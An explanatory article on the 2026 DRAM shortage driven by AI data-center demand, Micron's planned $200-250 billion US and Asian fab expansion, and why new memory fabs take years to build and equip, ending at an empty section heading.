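# Micron's $200 billion expansion and why new memory fabs cannot end the 2026 shortage quickly

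## What are memory chips, and why did they run short in 2026?

Memory chips store data and programs for computers, phones, cars and most other electronic devices. Nearly all are one of two types, DRAM or NAND flash. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory that holds whatever a processor is using, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power and is used in solid-state drives, phones and memory cards. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM.

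In 2026 the world had its worst memory shortage in decades. Companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) ordered far more memory than manufacturers could produce, and everyone else had to pay several times the old price or go without. Micron plans to spend $200 billion on expansion in the United States, including two new factories at its headquarters in Boise, Idaho. How soon the expansion can ease the shortage depends on how memory factories work and what keeps the existing ones from producing more.

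### DRAM, NAND and HBM

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, and a transistor, which controls access to it. A charged capacitor stands for a 1 and an empty one for a 0. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. But DRAM is fast, and data reach the processor in roughly a ten-millionth of a second.

A NAND cell traps its charge inside an insulator, where it stays for years. Reading NAND takes hundreds of times longer than reading DRAM, and writing takes even longer. But each bit costs far less, partly because makers stack the cells in hundreds of layers on one chip. That is why a laptop might have 16 gigabytes of DRAM and a terabyte of NAND.

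DRAM comes in several forms. PCs and ordinary servers use DDR5 or its predecessor, DDR4. Phones use low-power versions (LPDDR), which data centers have also begun to buy. All of these count here as conventional DRAM. The exception is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips wired together vertically and placed right beside an AI processor.

HBM is fast mostly because it has so many data connections. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048. Micron reports a speed of over 11 gigabits per second per connection for its version in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), so one stack can deliver about 2.8 terabytes per second. A common DDR5 module has 64 connections at 6.4 gigabits per second each, for a total of about 51 gigabytes per second. Matching one HBM4 stack would take about 55 of these modules.

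### From wafer to bits

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimeters across. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, project a circuit pattern onto it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this cycle over several months, for hundreds of steps in total. The finished wafer holds hundreds of identical chips or more. Workers and machines test the chips, saw the wafer apart and package the good ones.

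A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the machines stand in a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air. The cleanroom's floor space limits how many machines a fab can hold.

Some chips on every wafer fail anyway. The share that work is the yield, which usually starts low with a new manufacturing technology and climbs as engineers track down the faults. A generation of that technology is a process node, and a newer node usually fits more bits on each wafer. Put together, these give the bit supply, the amount of memory produced, counted in bits:

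bit supply = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × bits per chip

Suppose a wafer holds 1,000 chips of 16 gigabits each and 80% of them work. It yields 12,800 gigabits, or 1,600 gigabytes. A maker that wants 30% more memory can process 30% more wafers, or it can move to a node that gets about 2,080 gigabytes out of each one. (Better yield helps too, but a mature fab has little left to gain there.)

In recent years makers have relied heavily on better nodes. Micron told investors in December 2025 that its newest DRAM node, 1-gamma, would be the main source of its DRAM bit growth in 2026 and would account for most of its DRAM bits in the second half of the year. It expected the whole industry to ship about 20% more bits in 2026 than in 2025, which might have been enough in an ordinary year.

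### Three companies and a few small ones

Samsung took 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, for a combined share of about 87%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A firm that sells more of the expensive kinds of DRAM will have a larger share of revenue than of output, measured in bits.

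China's CXMT is the largest DRAM maker outside the big three. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reported that another research firm, Counterpoint, put CXMT's share at 9%, down from 10% a quarter earlier. The Taiwanese firms Nanya, Winbond and PSMC make older types of DRAM and have been filling gaps that the big three leave as they move to newer nodes. Nanya's revenue rose almost 60% in one quarter, but only to $4.18 billion in a market of $192.6 billion. Most buyers have no other supplier to turn to if the big three cannot supply them.

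### The slump before the shortage

The memory industry has long swung between boom and bust, because factories take years to build and demand can change in months. During the pandemic, people bought laptops, consoles and phones to use at home, and cloud companies bought servers, so memory makers expanded. In 2022 demand fell sharply. Device makers had large stocks of chips and used those instead of buying more, and prices fell until memory makers were losing money on much of what they sold.

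Memory makers cut back sharply. Micron said in November 2022 that it would start about 20% fewer wafers, SK hynix planned to halve its capital spending for 2023, and Samsung, which had resisted production cuts in earlier slumps, announced them in April 2023. Micron still lost almost $6 billion in its 2023 financial year.

A maker can undo a cut in wafer starts within months by switching idle machines back on, but it has no such quick way to undo a cut in construction. If the companies had begun more halls in 2022 and 2023, they might have been filling them with machines in 2025 and 2026. Their decision was understandable, since few people in early 2023 were forecasting what came next and the companies were losing billions, but it left the industry with little room to grow.

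AI demand for memory grew strongly in 2024, at first for HBM. HBM takes up so much wafer capacity that, according to Micron, each bit of it displaces about three bits of DDR5. In December 2025, Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously expected. The 2028 figure is more than the entire DRAM market was worth in 2024.

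Forecasts of demand rose sharply in the last few months of 2025. In September, Micron had expected the number of servers sold that year to grow by 10%; in December, it expected growth in the high teens. It also raised its estimate of the year's growth in DRAM demand from the high teens to the low twenties. Customers' plans for AI data centers had caused most of the increase, but many people were also replacing PCs because Microsoft had ended support for Windows 10, and the share of flagship phones with 12 gigabytes of DRAM had more than doubled in a year, to 59%.

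The makers had no spare output to meet even a few points of extra demand, and customers' forecasts for 2026 were rising faster still. Micron had already agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026. It said it was "disappointed to be unable to meet demand from our customers, across all market segments."

### Why running AI takes so much memory

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, using huge amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both need a lot of memory, but training needs more for each copy of the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes over a terabyte before any data are loaded. Inference, however, continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model and on as many processors as serving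 them requires. It also strains memory in two ways that training does not.

One strain is on memory speed, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read essentially all the model's parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 and which is modest by 2026 standards, occupies 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Writing 50 tokens a second for one user therefore means reading 3.5 terabytes a second, more than one stack of HBM4 can deliver. As a result, the processor's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the reading, but all the parameters still have to be held in memory.

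Operators get around some of this by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. But serving more users adds to the second strain, which is space. The system stores intermediate results for each token so far in a key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache in its usual format takes 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes 33 gigabytes. Ten such conversations need 330 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as the model itself, and users can share cached results only where their texts overlap.

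AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling other software, add to both. They also run a lot of ordinary code, which needs ordinary processors (CPUs) with conventional DRAM. Counterpoint found that AI data centers used to have four AI processors for each CPU and now have two, with the ratio heading toward one to one, according to 凤凰网. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, roughly three times as much as in the previous generation.

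Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show that HBM revenue had only about doubled in a year, while revenue from DDR memory had risen 500% and from LPDDR nearly 400%. HBM's share of DRAM revenue had fallen. These figures complicate the usual account of the shortage. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the shortages across industries to AI demand for HBM.

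Some of that is probably due to when makers set their prices. If other makers fixed their HBM prices in advance, as Micron did, their HBM revenue could not rise with the market, whereas conventional DRAM revenue could. So the revenue shares are a poor guide to how makers divided their wafers. Still, TrendForce names extra orders from North American cloud companies for server modules, which are conventional DRAM, as the main reason contract prices rose that quarter. AI demand looks like the cause either way, since it first diverted wafers to HBM and then increased orders for conventional DRAM as well.

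The big cloud companies could afford higher memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that they would nearly double their capital spending in 2026, and that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of the total. A phone maker with thin margins can't keep bidding against them for long.

### What happened to prices

Memory sells at several prices, which can differ widely. Large customers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers for a month, a quarter or longer. Traders and smaller firms buy on the spot market, where prices change daily. People upgrading a PC pay retail prices.

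By February 2026, contract prices had risen more than 170% in a year. One reseller's DDR5 prices had risen nearly 500% since September 2025, so a kit that had cost $100 cost almost $600. The two figures are compatible because the reseller's starts around the time demand forecasts began to jump and covers retail buyers, who have no contracts to protect them and are supplied last. The reseller's figure also comes from a single shop, so it doesn't represent the market price.

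The average contract price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip used in PCs rose from $11.50 in January 2026 to $24 in July, the highest since the series began in 2016, according to 李 in *韩国存储又涨价了！传统DRAM、NAND双双创多年新高*. Each chip holds one gigabyte, so the chips for a 16-gigabyte PC went from $184 to $384. DDR4 is an old product that the big makers are phasing out, so its price may exaggerate the general rise. At the start of December, the Korean business daily 이데일리, citing Nikkei, reported in *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) that DRAM prices had set records for ten months running and were more than double their level at the end of 2025.

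Very little of the industry's extra revenue came from selling more memory. According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, were up only about 4%. 凤凰网 does not give the base period for the 4%. If it is also a year, the average price per bit rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, and shipments grew far more slowly than the 20% Micron had expected.

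Contract prices were still rising in the fourth quarter, but more slowly. This is weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because prices can also stop rising when buyers give up. Evertiq reports that TrendForce attributes the slowdown to long-term agreements, which cap the price of nearly half the memory bought, and to PC and phone makers being close to the most they can pay, although TrendForce also expects shipments to grow.

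### Why existing fabs cannot just run harder

At these prices, every maker would like to sell more. In 2023 they could have done so by restarting idle machines, but by late 2025 few machines were still idle. Micron's accounts for the quarter that ended that November reflect this. DRAM revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter, with prices up about 20% and the number of bits shipped up only slightly.

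Fabs already run day and night because their machines are too expensive to leave idle. Engineers cannot speed the machines up much. Each film takes a certain time to grow and each pattern a certain time to expose, and every wafer returns to the same types of machine dozens of times. Rushing a step or skipping maintenance lowers the yield, which cancels the gain in output. Making more wafers therefore requires more machines and more cleanroom space to hold them.

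Moving to a newer node gets more bits from each wafer, but a converted hall tends to finish fewer wafers a month because newer nodes generally involve more steps and bulkier equipment. Total output rises only if the gain in bits per wafer outweighs that loss. HBM strains capacity further because it uses more wafer area for each bit and also needs clean space for stacking and testing.

Micron concluded in December 2025 that meeting demand required more cleanroom space, and that such space was taking longer to build in every region. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reported that Samsung gave investors a similar explanation in October 2026, saying it could not raise supply quickly because new production sites and equipment take time. Micron did raise its planned capital spending for the 2026 financial year from $18 billion to about $20 billion, mostly for HBM and 1-gamma. It also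 brought forward its equipment orders, but those machines have to fit into its existing cleanrooms until new ones open.

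## What does Micron's $200 billion buy, and when?

Micron plans to spend most of the $200 billion on the cleanrooms that the industry lacked in 2026 and on machines to fill them. It set this figure before the shortage became severe. When Micron (2025) announced the plan on June 12, 2025, its latest quarterly revenue was $9.3 billion. By September 2026, it was $54.2 billion, according to KSL's *Micron forecasts quarterly revenue, profit above estimates on AI memory demand*. The plan began as a long-term program to keep Micron's market share and make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, and Micron has since sped up parts of it.

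### How the total adds up

The 2025 plan consisted of about $150 billion for manufacturing and $50 billion for research and development, all in the United States. Micron said that $30 billion of the manufacturing money went beyond its previous plans, so it had already announced about $120 billion, most of it for a complex in New York that it first described in 2022. The extra $30 billion was for a second fab in Boise, improvements to a fab in Virginia and a US operation for packaging HBM.

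The Trump administration took credit for the full $200 billion, which the White House's *Micron Announces Massive Chips Investment, Onshoring Production* listed among the investments secured since the president took office. By Micron's own figures, at most $80 billion was new, and that assumes none of the research money would have been spent anyway.

A good part of the $50 billion for research and development is probably money Micron would have spent anyway to stay in the memory business. It has long done much of this work in Boise. Micron spent about $3.8 billion on it worldwide in its 2025 financial year. At that rate $50 billion would last about 13 years, although the budget may well grow.

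Research eventually adds to supply through newer nodes. Micron expects its next DRAM and NAND nodes to enter volume production in the second half of 2027, according to *美光电话会*, 鲍's Chinese report and AI-assisted transcript of the company's September 2026 earnings call. But the research budget does not add production cleanrooms, so only the $150 billion is much of a guide to how many more wafers Micron could process.

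The Wall Street Journal reported on the expansion in February 2026, when buyers were paying several times the old price for memory. Micron had announced the $200 billion total eight months earlier. The article mostly added detail about Boise, including the cost and size of the two fabs there, and presented the whole program as an answer to the AI memory bottleneck.

The $200 billion covers only the United States, with about $50 billion for Boise, about $100 billion for New York and $50 billion for research. The few billion for Virginia and the packaging operation are too small to change the rounded total. Some later accounts leave out research and reach $200 billion by adding Boise, New York and a new fab in Hiroshima, Japan, but Hiroshima costs about $10 billion, so those three come to only about $160 billion.

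### Boise

Micron is spending the $50 billion in Boise to more than double its 450-acre headquarters campus. The two new fabs, ID1 and ID2, will each have 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, about the size of ten American football fields. Together, the cleanrooms will cover 28 acres, a small part of the site. Much of the rest is for offices, laboratories, and the buildings and equipment that supply the cleanrooms with power, very pure water, gases and filtered air.

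Crews had to blast away rock before they could lay foundations. The fabs also take huge amounts of steel and concrete, partly because of their size and partly because the floors have to be unusually stiff. The machines print lines thousands of times thinner than a hair, and vibration would blur them.

Micron expects the first wafers from ID1 in mid-2027 and from ID2 in late 2028, both earlier than it once planned. It began designing ID2 only in the summer of 2025, according to AllMind AI's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, and described it then as capacity for the years beyond 2028.

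Micron develops new memory technology in Boise and then has to transfer each process to its fabs, most of which are in Asia. With fabs in Boise too, the engineers who developed a process can help fix it when the yield is low. Micron expects this to bring new products, including HBM, to market faster. It also expects to save money by sharing services between the two fabs.

### New York, Virginia and packaging

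The largest item in the total is also among the last due to produce chips. Micron plans to build up to four fabs at Clay, near Syracuse, New York, for about $100 billion. It broke ground in January 2026. On July 9, Micron (2026) announced that it was pouring the first concrete, more than a quarter ahead of its original plan, and had chosen the engineering firm Bechtel to manage construction of the first fab. It expects the first wafers in 2030.

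Micron plans 600,000 square feet of cleanroom for each New York fab, the same as for each Boise fab. At both sites, the planned spending comes to about $25 billion per fab, or $42,000 per square foot of cleanroom, including machines. So the New York figure looks like a planning estimate for four standard fabs, and actual costs in the 2030s could be very different.

By July 2026 Micron had only begun to spend the $100 billion planned for its New York complex. The company said that about $675 million had gone to contractors and suppliers based in the state, and that this was more than half the value of the contracts awarded so far. Those contracts were therefore worth less than $1.35 billion in total, or under 1.4% of the $100 billion. Micron originally expected the complex to take more than 20 years to reach full size, and its plan is for "up to four" fabs, so it could build fewer.

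Boise got ahead of New York partly because it was easier to start building there. In June 2025, the New York project was still waiting for state and federal environmental reviews, while Micron had already passed major construction milestones on ID1. Micron said at the time that ID2 would open before the first New York fab.

In Manassas, Virginia, Micron is modernizing and expanding an existing fab at a planned cost of about $2 billion. It is bringing over 1-alpha, an older DRAM node it has been using in Taiwan, and began initial production of 1-alpha DDR4 early in 2026. Manassas is the only one of the US projects to have produced memory by the end of the year. The chips are for cars, factories, medical equipment, aircraft and weapons, whose makers need the same part for many years. They matter to those buyers, particularly as the big memory makers phase out DDR4, but they won't do much to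 lower laptop prices.

The last part of the manufacturing expansion is a US operation to package HBM. Micron plans to start on it after completing ID2, so it is unlikely to package HBM in the United States before 2029. Manufacturing Dive reported in June 2025 that ID2 would house the company's HBM production. ID2 may make the DRAM chips for HBM from the start, but until the US packaging operation opens, Micron will have to send them from Boise to Asia to be made into HBM.

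### Japan and Singapore

Micron is also building in Asia, where it makes most of its memory. These projects are in addition to the $200 billion, and some will start producing memory before ID2.

Micron is constructing a building beside its existing DRAM fab in Hiroshima. Nikkei reported in November 2025 that the project would cost 1.5 trillion yen, about $9.6 billion, and would make HBM. Micron broke ground in the summer of 2026 and has planned to move machines in during the second half of 2028. The first output is due at the end of that year, according to 鲍's transcript. That is very soon after the machines arrive for a new fab, so any output in 2028 is likely to be tiny.

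Micron told investors in September that the building's extra space would support its moves to newer nodes. The space should offset some of the wafer output that a fab usually loses during such a move. That lets Micron make more bits, but probably adds fewer than a separate fab with the same floor space would.

One of Micron's two projects in Singapore is an HBM packaging plant, which it announced in January 2025 at a cost of about $7 billion. 鲍 reports that the plant's cleanroom was ahead of schedule and that Micron expected first output early in 2027. That is sooner than any of the new fabs, but the plant makes no DRAM. It packages chips from other sites into HBM, so it can relieve a shortage of packaging but not of wafers.

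The other is a NAND fab. In January 2026 Micron said it would invest about $24 billion in it over ten years and that the fab would eventually have 700,000 square feet of cleanroom. It expects the first wafers in the second half of 2028. Data centers are the main reason to build it. By the summer of 2026, data-center solid-state drives brought in more than two thirds of Micron's NAND revenue.

The table lists the targets as of the September 2026 call. The costs come from Micron or press reports and cover each project as a whole. Most of the projects continue well past their first output.

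| Site | Purpose | Approximate cost | Target for first output | In the US total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boise, Idaho (ID1) | New DRAM fab | $50 billion with ID2 | Mid-2027 | Yes |
| Boise, Idaho (ID2) | New DRAM fab | $50 billion with ID1 | Late 2028 | Yes |
| Clay, New York | Up to four new DRAM fabs | $100 billion | 2030, first fab | Yes |
| Manassas, Virginia | Older DRAM for cars, industry and defense | $2 billion | Began early in 2026 | Yes |
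| US HBM packaging | Stacking DRAM chips into HBM | No separate figure | After ID2 is complete | Yes |
| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM, room for newer nodes | $9.6 billion | Machines from the second half of 2028, first output around the end of the year | No |
| Singapore, packaging | Stacking DRAM chips into HBM | $7 billion | Early 2027 | No |
| Singapore, NAND | New NAND fab | $24 billion over ten years | Second half of 2028 | No |

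ID1 is the only new DRAM fab on the list with a target before the second half of 2028. Micron also expects meaningful shipments by mid-2027 from Tongluo, an existing fab it bought in Taiwan. Everything else that would add DRAM wafers comes at least a year later.

### From $200 billion to $250 billion

On the day of the concrete pour in New York, Micron raised its planned US investment from $200 billion to more than $250 billion through 2035, and KSL reported the same figure at the end of September. Micron did not announce any additional fabs with the increase. The plan still has two fabs in Idaho and up to four in New York. Micron did not say how much of the increase was for each site or for research.

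The other numbers hardly changed. Micron estimated 90,000 jobs in 2025 and "more than 90,000" in 2026, and its goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States stayed the same. If the US share is not going up, Micron expects either to make more memory everywhere or to pay more for the same fabs. Both are plausible, given how fast demand and construction were growing.

The two totals may also cover different periods. The 2025 announcement had no end date and included a New York complex planned to take two decades or more, while the 2026 figure runs to 2035. The public figures don't show how much of the increase is new spending. Micron said it was accelerating its investments, so part of the increase could be money it had previously expected to spend in the late 2030s or the 2040s. Alternatively, the later New York fabs could fall partly outside the new total, in which case the real increase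 is larger than $50 billion.

Micron gave more detail about its plan to invest up to $3 billion in US suppliers. Futurum's *Micron’s $250B U.S. Investment Finds Its Edge on Korea’s Memory Juggernaut* (2026) describes this as a separate commitment, led by $500 million in financing for GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of raw silicon wafers. Micron also signed a ten-year agreement to buy wafers. Reuters' *Micron boosts U.S. investment plan again, commits $250 billion through 2035* (2026) counts the $3 billion as part of the $250 billion. The difference is only about 1% of the total, and it matters less than the wafer supply, because a new fab can't make chips without wafers.

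The dates for Boise did not change. In the same announcement, Micron gave mid-2027 for ID1 and late 2028 for ID2, and it repeated both dates in September. The extra $50 billion does not seem to add any DRAM supply before 2028.

### What Micron spends in a year

Capital spending is a better guide to what Micron is doing now. It covers buildings and machines worldwide but leaves out the running costs of research, such as salaries. Micron subtracts the government incentives it has received before reporting the figure, so it pays its builders and suppliers somewhat more than the figure shows.

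Micron's net capital spending was $13.8 billion in the financial year that ended in August 2025, according to its *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025). At that rate, the $150 billion pledged for US manufacturing would have taken almost 11 years of the company's worldwide capital spending, so Micron was promising a large increase when it made the pledge.

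By December 2025, Micron had raised its planned capital spending for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion. In March 2026 it raised the figure again, to more than $25 billion, while analysts had expected $22.4 billion. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that the increase overshadowed a generally strong forecast. Investors have seen expensive expansions by memory companies end badly before.

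Micron's quarterly figures suggest that its capital spending exceeded even the March minimum. It spent $4.5 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, and Micron (2026) reported $7.1 billion for the third. In the fourth quarter, its operations brought in $44 billion in cash, of which $33.2 billion remained after capital spending, so it spent about $10.8 billion. If second-quarter spending was between the first- and third-quarter figures, the year's total was $27 billion to $30 billion, about twice the fiscal 2025 figure.

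Micron's planned spending for fiscal 2027 grew even faster. In March 2026 the company said it would spend at least $10 billion more than in fiscal 2026, which implied more than $35 billion. By the end of September it expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half. 信報's *美股業績丨美光季績勝估計 上調盈利及資本開支預測* gives $11.5 billion for the first quarter, which leaves about $13.5 billion for the second. Micron said it would spend more in the second half than in the first, so the year should come to more than $50 billion, over three and a half times what it spent in fiscal 2025.

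鲍 reports that most of the increase will go to construction. A machine installed in an existing cleanroom can add output fairly quickly, but a new building produces nothing until Micron has finished and equipped it. Much of the fiscal 2027 spending will therefore go toward memory that customers will get in 2028 or later.

The $250 billion looks less extraordinary next to these figures. Spread evenly from July 2026 to the end of 2035, it comes to about $26 billion a year, including research. Micron does not publish how much of its budget it spends in the United States, but if half of its fiscal 2027 budget went there, it would be close to that pace before counting research. The comparison also assumes that Micron can keep spending at a rate it has only just reached, in an industry where spending has often collapsed.

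### Public money

The US government is paying for part of the American fabs in two ways. The better known is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set up grants for chip factories. Micron can receive up to $6.4 billion under the act for the two Idaho fabs, two of the New York fabs and its site in Manassas, Virginia. The Manassas share is $275 million.

The $6.1 billion in grants for Idaho and New York is about 4% of the $150 billion for manufacturing. Micron's *Manufacturing Expansion* connects the grants to about $50 billion of capital spending through 2030, and they are 12% of that. The second comparison seems fairer to me because the grants apply to the early fabs, not the whole program.

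The government pays the grants in stages, as a company meets targets for construction, technology and production. In June 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported that it was unclear how much Micron had received. By that September, Micron had confirmed a payment for a construction milestone at ID1, according to AllMind AI's transcript.

The other federal support is a tax credit for chip factories, which is probably worth far more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the cost of qualifying buildings and machines. If all $50 billion of the Boise project qualified, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion, nearly three times Micron's CHIPS grants for all sites combined. The actual credit will be smaller because some spending, such as the cost of offices, does not qualify. The 2025 law also kept the rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026. Micron had supported a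 four-year extension. Without one, its later New York fabs could be ineligible unless they count as part of a project already under way.

States and foreign governments also contribute. New York has offered up to $5.5 billion in tax credits over the life of the Clay complex, tied to jobs and investment, and its public power authority is supplying cheap electricity. Idaho exempts the construction materials from sales tax. Japan has promised up to 500 billion yen for Hiroshima, a third of the reported cost.

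### How firm the plan is

The pledge is a statement of intent. Micron commits itself legally only when it signs a contract with a builder or orders machines, and it does that one stage at a time. Both announcements included the usual warning that actual results could differ and that Micron had no duty to update the announcements. In July 2026 it also said it would stay "responsive to the market environment", which in practice means that it may slow down if prices fall, as it did in the last slump.

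The risk of delay or cancellation varies widely by site. Micron has put so much into ID1 that stopping would make little sense, and it needs the Hiroshima space to keep its existing fab up to date. ID2 is less certain, though Micron would need a strong reason to abandon it. The later New York fabs are the easiest to postpone. They account for a large part of the $200 billion but should have little effect on how much memory Micron makes in 2029.

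Micron has firmer support from customers than in earlier booms. By September 2026 it had signed 26 strategic customer agreements, multi-year contracts in which the customer must pay for set volumes whether or not it takes them. Customers had backed these with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Micron's finance chief cited the agreements and the long lead times of new fabs as reasons for spending more on construction. But the longest agreements run to 2031, so they cover the early years of the Boise fabs and only the very beginning of the New York ones.

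Micron has enough money for the fabs it has started. Its operations brought in $44 billion in one quarter of 2026, almost the price of the whole Boise project. The company plans to increase payments to shareholders from December 9, 2026, two years after it signed its main CHIPS agreement, and eventually to return all its excess cash, mainly through share buybacks. Even with that much cash, it expects no wafers from ID1 until mid-2027.

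## Why does a memory fab take years to build and equip?

Micron announced ID1 and held its ground-breaking ceremony in September 2022. If the first wafers come out in mid-2027, as the company now plans, that will be about four years and nine months later. Some of that time was unavoidable, but Micron probably spent a good part of it waiting for the slump to end, so ID1 is a poor guide to how fast a company can build a fab when it is in a hurry.

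### From permit to first wafer

Before breaking ground on a large fab, a company can require an environmental review, a permit to fill wetlands, limits on air emissions and an agreement about wastewater. The time this takes varies greatly by site. Micron's New York project took more than three years to get from announcement to ground-breaking, while a company extending an existing complex already has industrial land with roads, drains and a power supply. During the review, architects can work on the design and the company can choose its contractors.

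Crews then clear, level and excavate the site. In New York this took just under six months, from the ground-breaking to the first concrete. Slides that Micron (2026) prepared for the county legislature in May still listed mass excavation as under way.

Builders next put up the shell, which is the foundations, frame, walls and roof, and then build the cleanroom inside it. Fans push the cleanroom's air down through filters in the ceiling, out through holes in the floor into a lower level with pumps and pipes, and back up to the top. Fitters can't install the filters until the shell keeps out rain and dust, but a fab is so long that they can start at one end while ironworkers are still working at the other.

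Companies rarely publish separate times for the shell and the cleanroom. At Micron's new building in Hiroshima, the two together should take about two to two and a half years, judging by the dates for groundbreaking and the first machines. The first phase has about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, half as much as ID1, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, was somewhat faster at Kumamoto, also in Japan. It began construction in April 2022 and opened the building in February 2024, with crews working around the clock.

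Other crews work on the power, water and gas supplies at the same time. A fab needs its own electrical substation, a plant that removes almost every impurity from its water, and separate pipes for dozens of gases, some toxic or flammable. This work delays the fab only if it is unfinished when engineers are ready to tune the machines. Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. By the mid-2020s, American buyers commonly waited more than two years for a large transformer.

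The machines go in last, although the company has to order many of them before the building has a roof. Fitters connect each one to power, water, gases, pumps and exhaust pipes, and the supplier's engineers align it. The chipmaker's engineers then process test wafers and adjust the machine until its results match those of an existing fab. TSMC started production at Kumamoto in December 2024, ten months after the opening. Its first fab in Arizona took about two years to get from the first machines, in December 2022, to production in late 2024. TSMC said it had too few workers skilled enough to install the equipment there.

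Crews can install machines in one part of the cleanroom while fitters finish another. But the fab can't complete a wafer until it has at least one working machine of every type the process uses, so a single late delivery can delay the whole line. Processing a wafer takes several months. For ID1 to finish its first wafers in mid-2027, it has to start processing them by about the beginning of spring, with nearly all of the necessary types of machine in place.

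Much of the work can overlap, but some steps must wait for others. Builders can't lay the foundations until the site is prepared, or fit out the cleanroom until the building has a roof. The machines can't go in until the air is clean, and the first wafer can't be made until all of this is done. Even with a fast builder and no permit delays, two years from ground-breaking to first wafers is close to the minimum for a large modern fab.

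### Waiting for machines

The machines that are hardest to get are the ones that print the finest patterns. A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate and focuses the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. How fine the lines can be depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

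smallest line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 when engineers push the process hard. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Most have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but they can print lines about 12 nanometers wide.

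The older machines can make finer patterns by splitting each one over several exposures. That takes more steps, machines and floor space, which memory makers are short of. One EUV exposure can replace several on the older machines.

EUV light is difficult to produce and handle. A laser hits about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Glass and air absorb it, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. A complete machine weighs well over a hundred tons and travels in dozens of containers.

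Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for 2026 and planned to raise it by 30%, to about 85, for 2027. It was also looking into another 30% increase, to about 110, for 2028. Three months later, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 and that it was considering a larger expansion, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). Some customers had already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030.

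In calmer years, the usual estimate of the wait for an EUV machine was 12 to 18 months. ASML does not publish a current figure, but a chipmaker that asked for an extra machine in late 2026 could easily have to wait until 2029, unless another customer gave up a place. That could happen, because the shortfall includes customers' forecasts as well as firm orders.

Like its customers, ASML is held back by its need for cleanrooms. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, it is converting cleanroom space from research to production, cutting back on tests it considers unnecessary, and working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks. Building more cleanrooms and getting more mirrors and lasers from suppliers will take longer.

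Still, EUV probably limits memory fabs less than the headlines about ASML suggest, because DRAM needs it for only a few layers, while the most advanced processors need it for many. Suppose a large DRAM fab processes 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each, for a total of 500,000 exposures. A machine that handles 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time can do about 86,000 exposures in a 30-day month, so the fab needs six machines, or about 9% of ASML's 2026 capacity. That is a lot for one fab, but a big customer that ordered early should be able to get them. The fab can finish its first wafers with one EUV machine, so a shortage is more likely to slow the increase in output than to delay the opening.

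The same fab needs hundreds of other machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make most of the machines that deposit films and etch patterns, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. In normal times these machines often arrive within about six months, but some buyers waited more than a year during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) warned that new wafer capacity worldwide was taking longer to obtain and costing more.

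Chipmakers can save some time after delivery by installing machines quickly. Micron installed the first EUV machine at its Japanese fab in the summer of 2025 and said no one had completed an EUV installation faster. It did not say how long the installation took, but the saving is presumably weeks in a project that lasts years.

### Nearly five years for ID1

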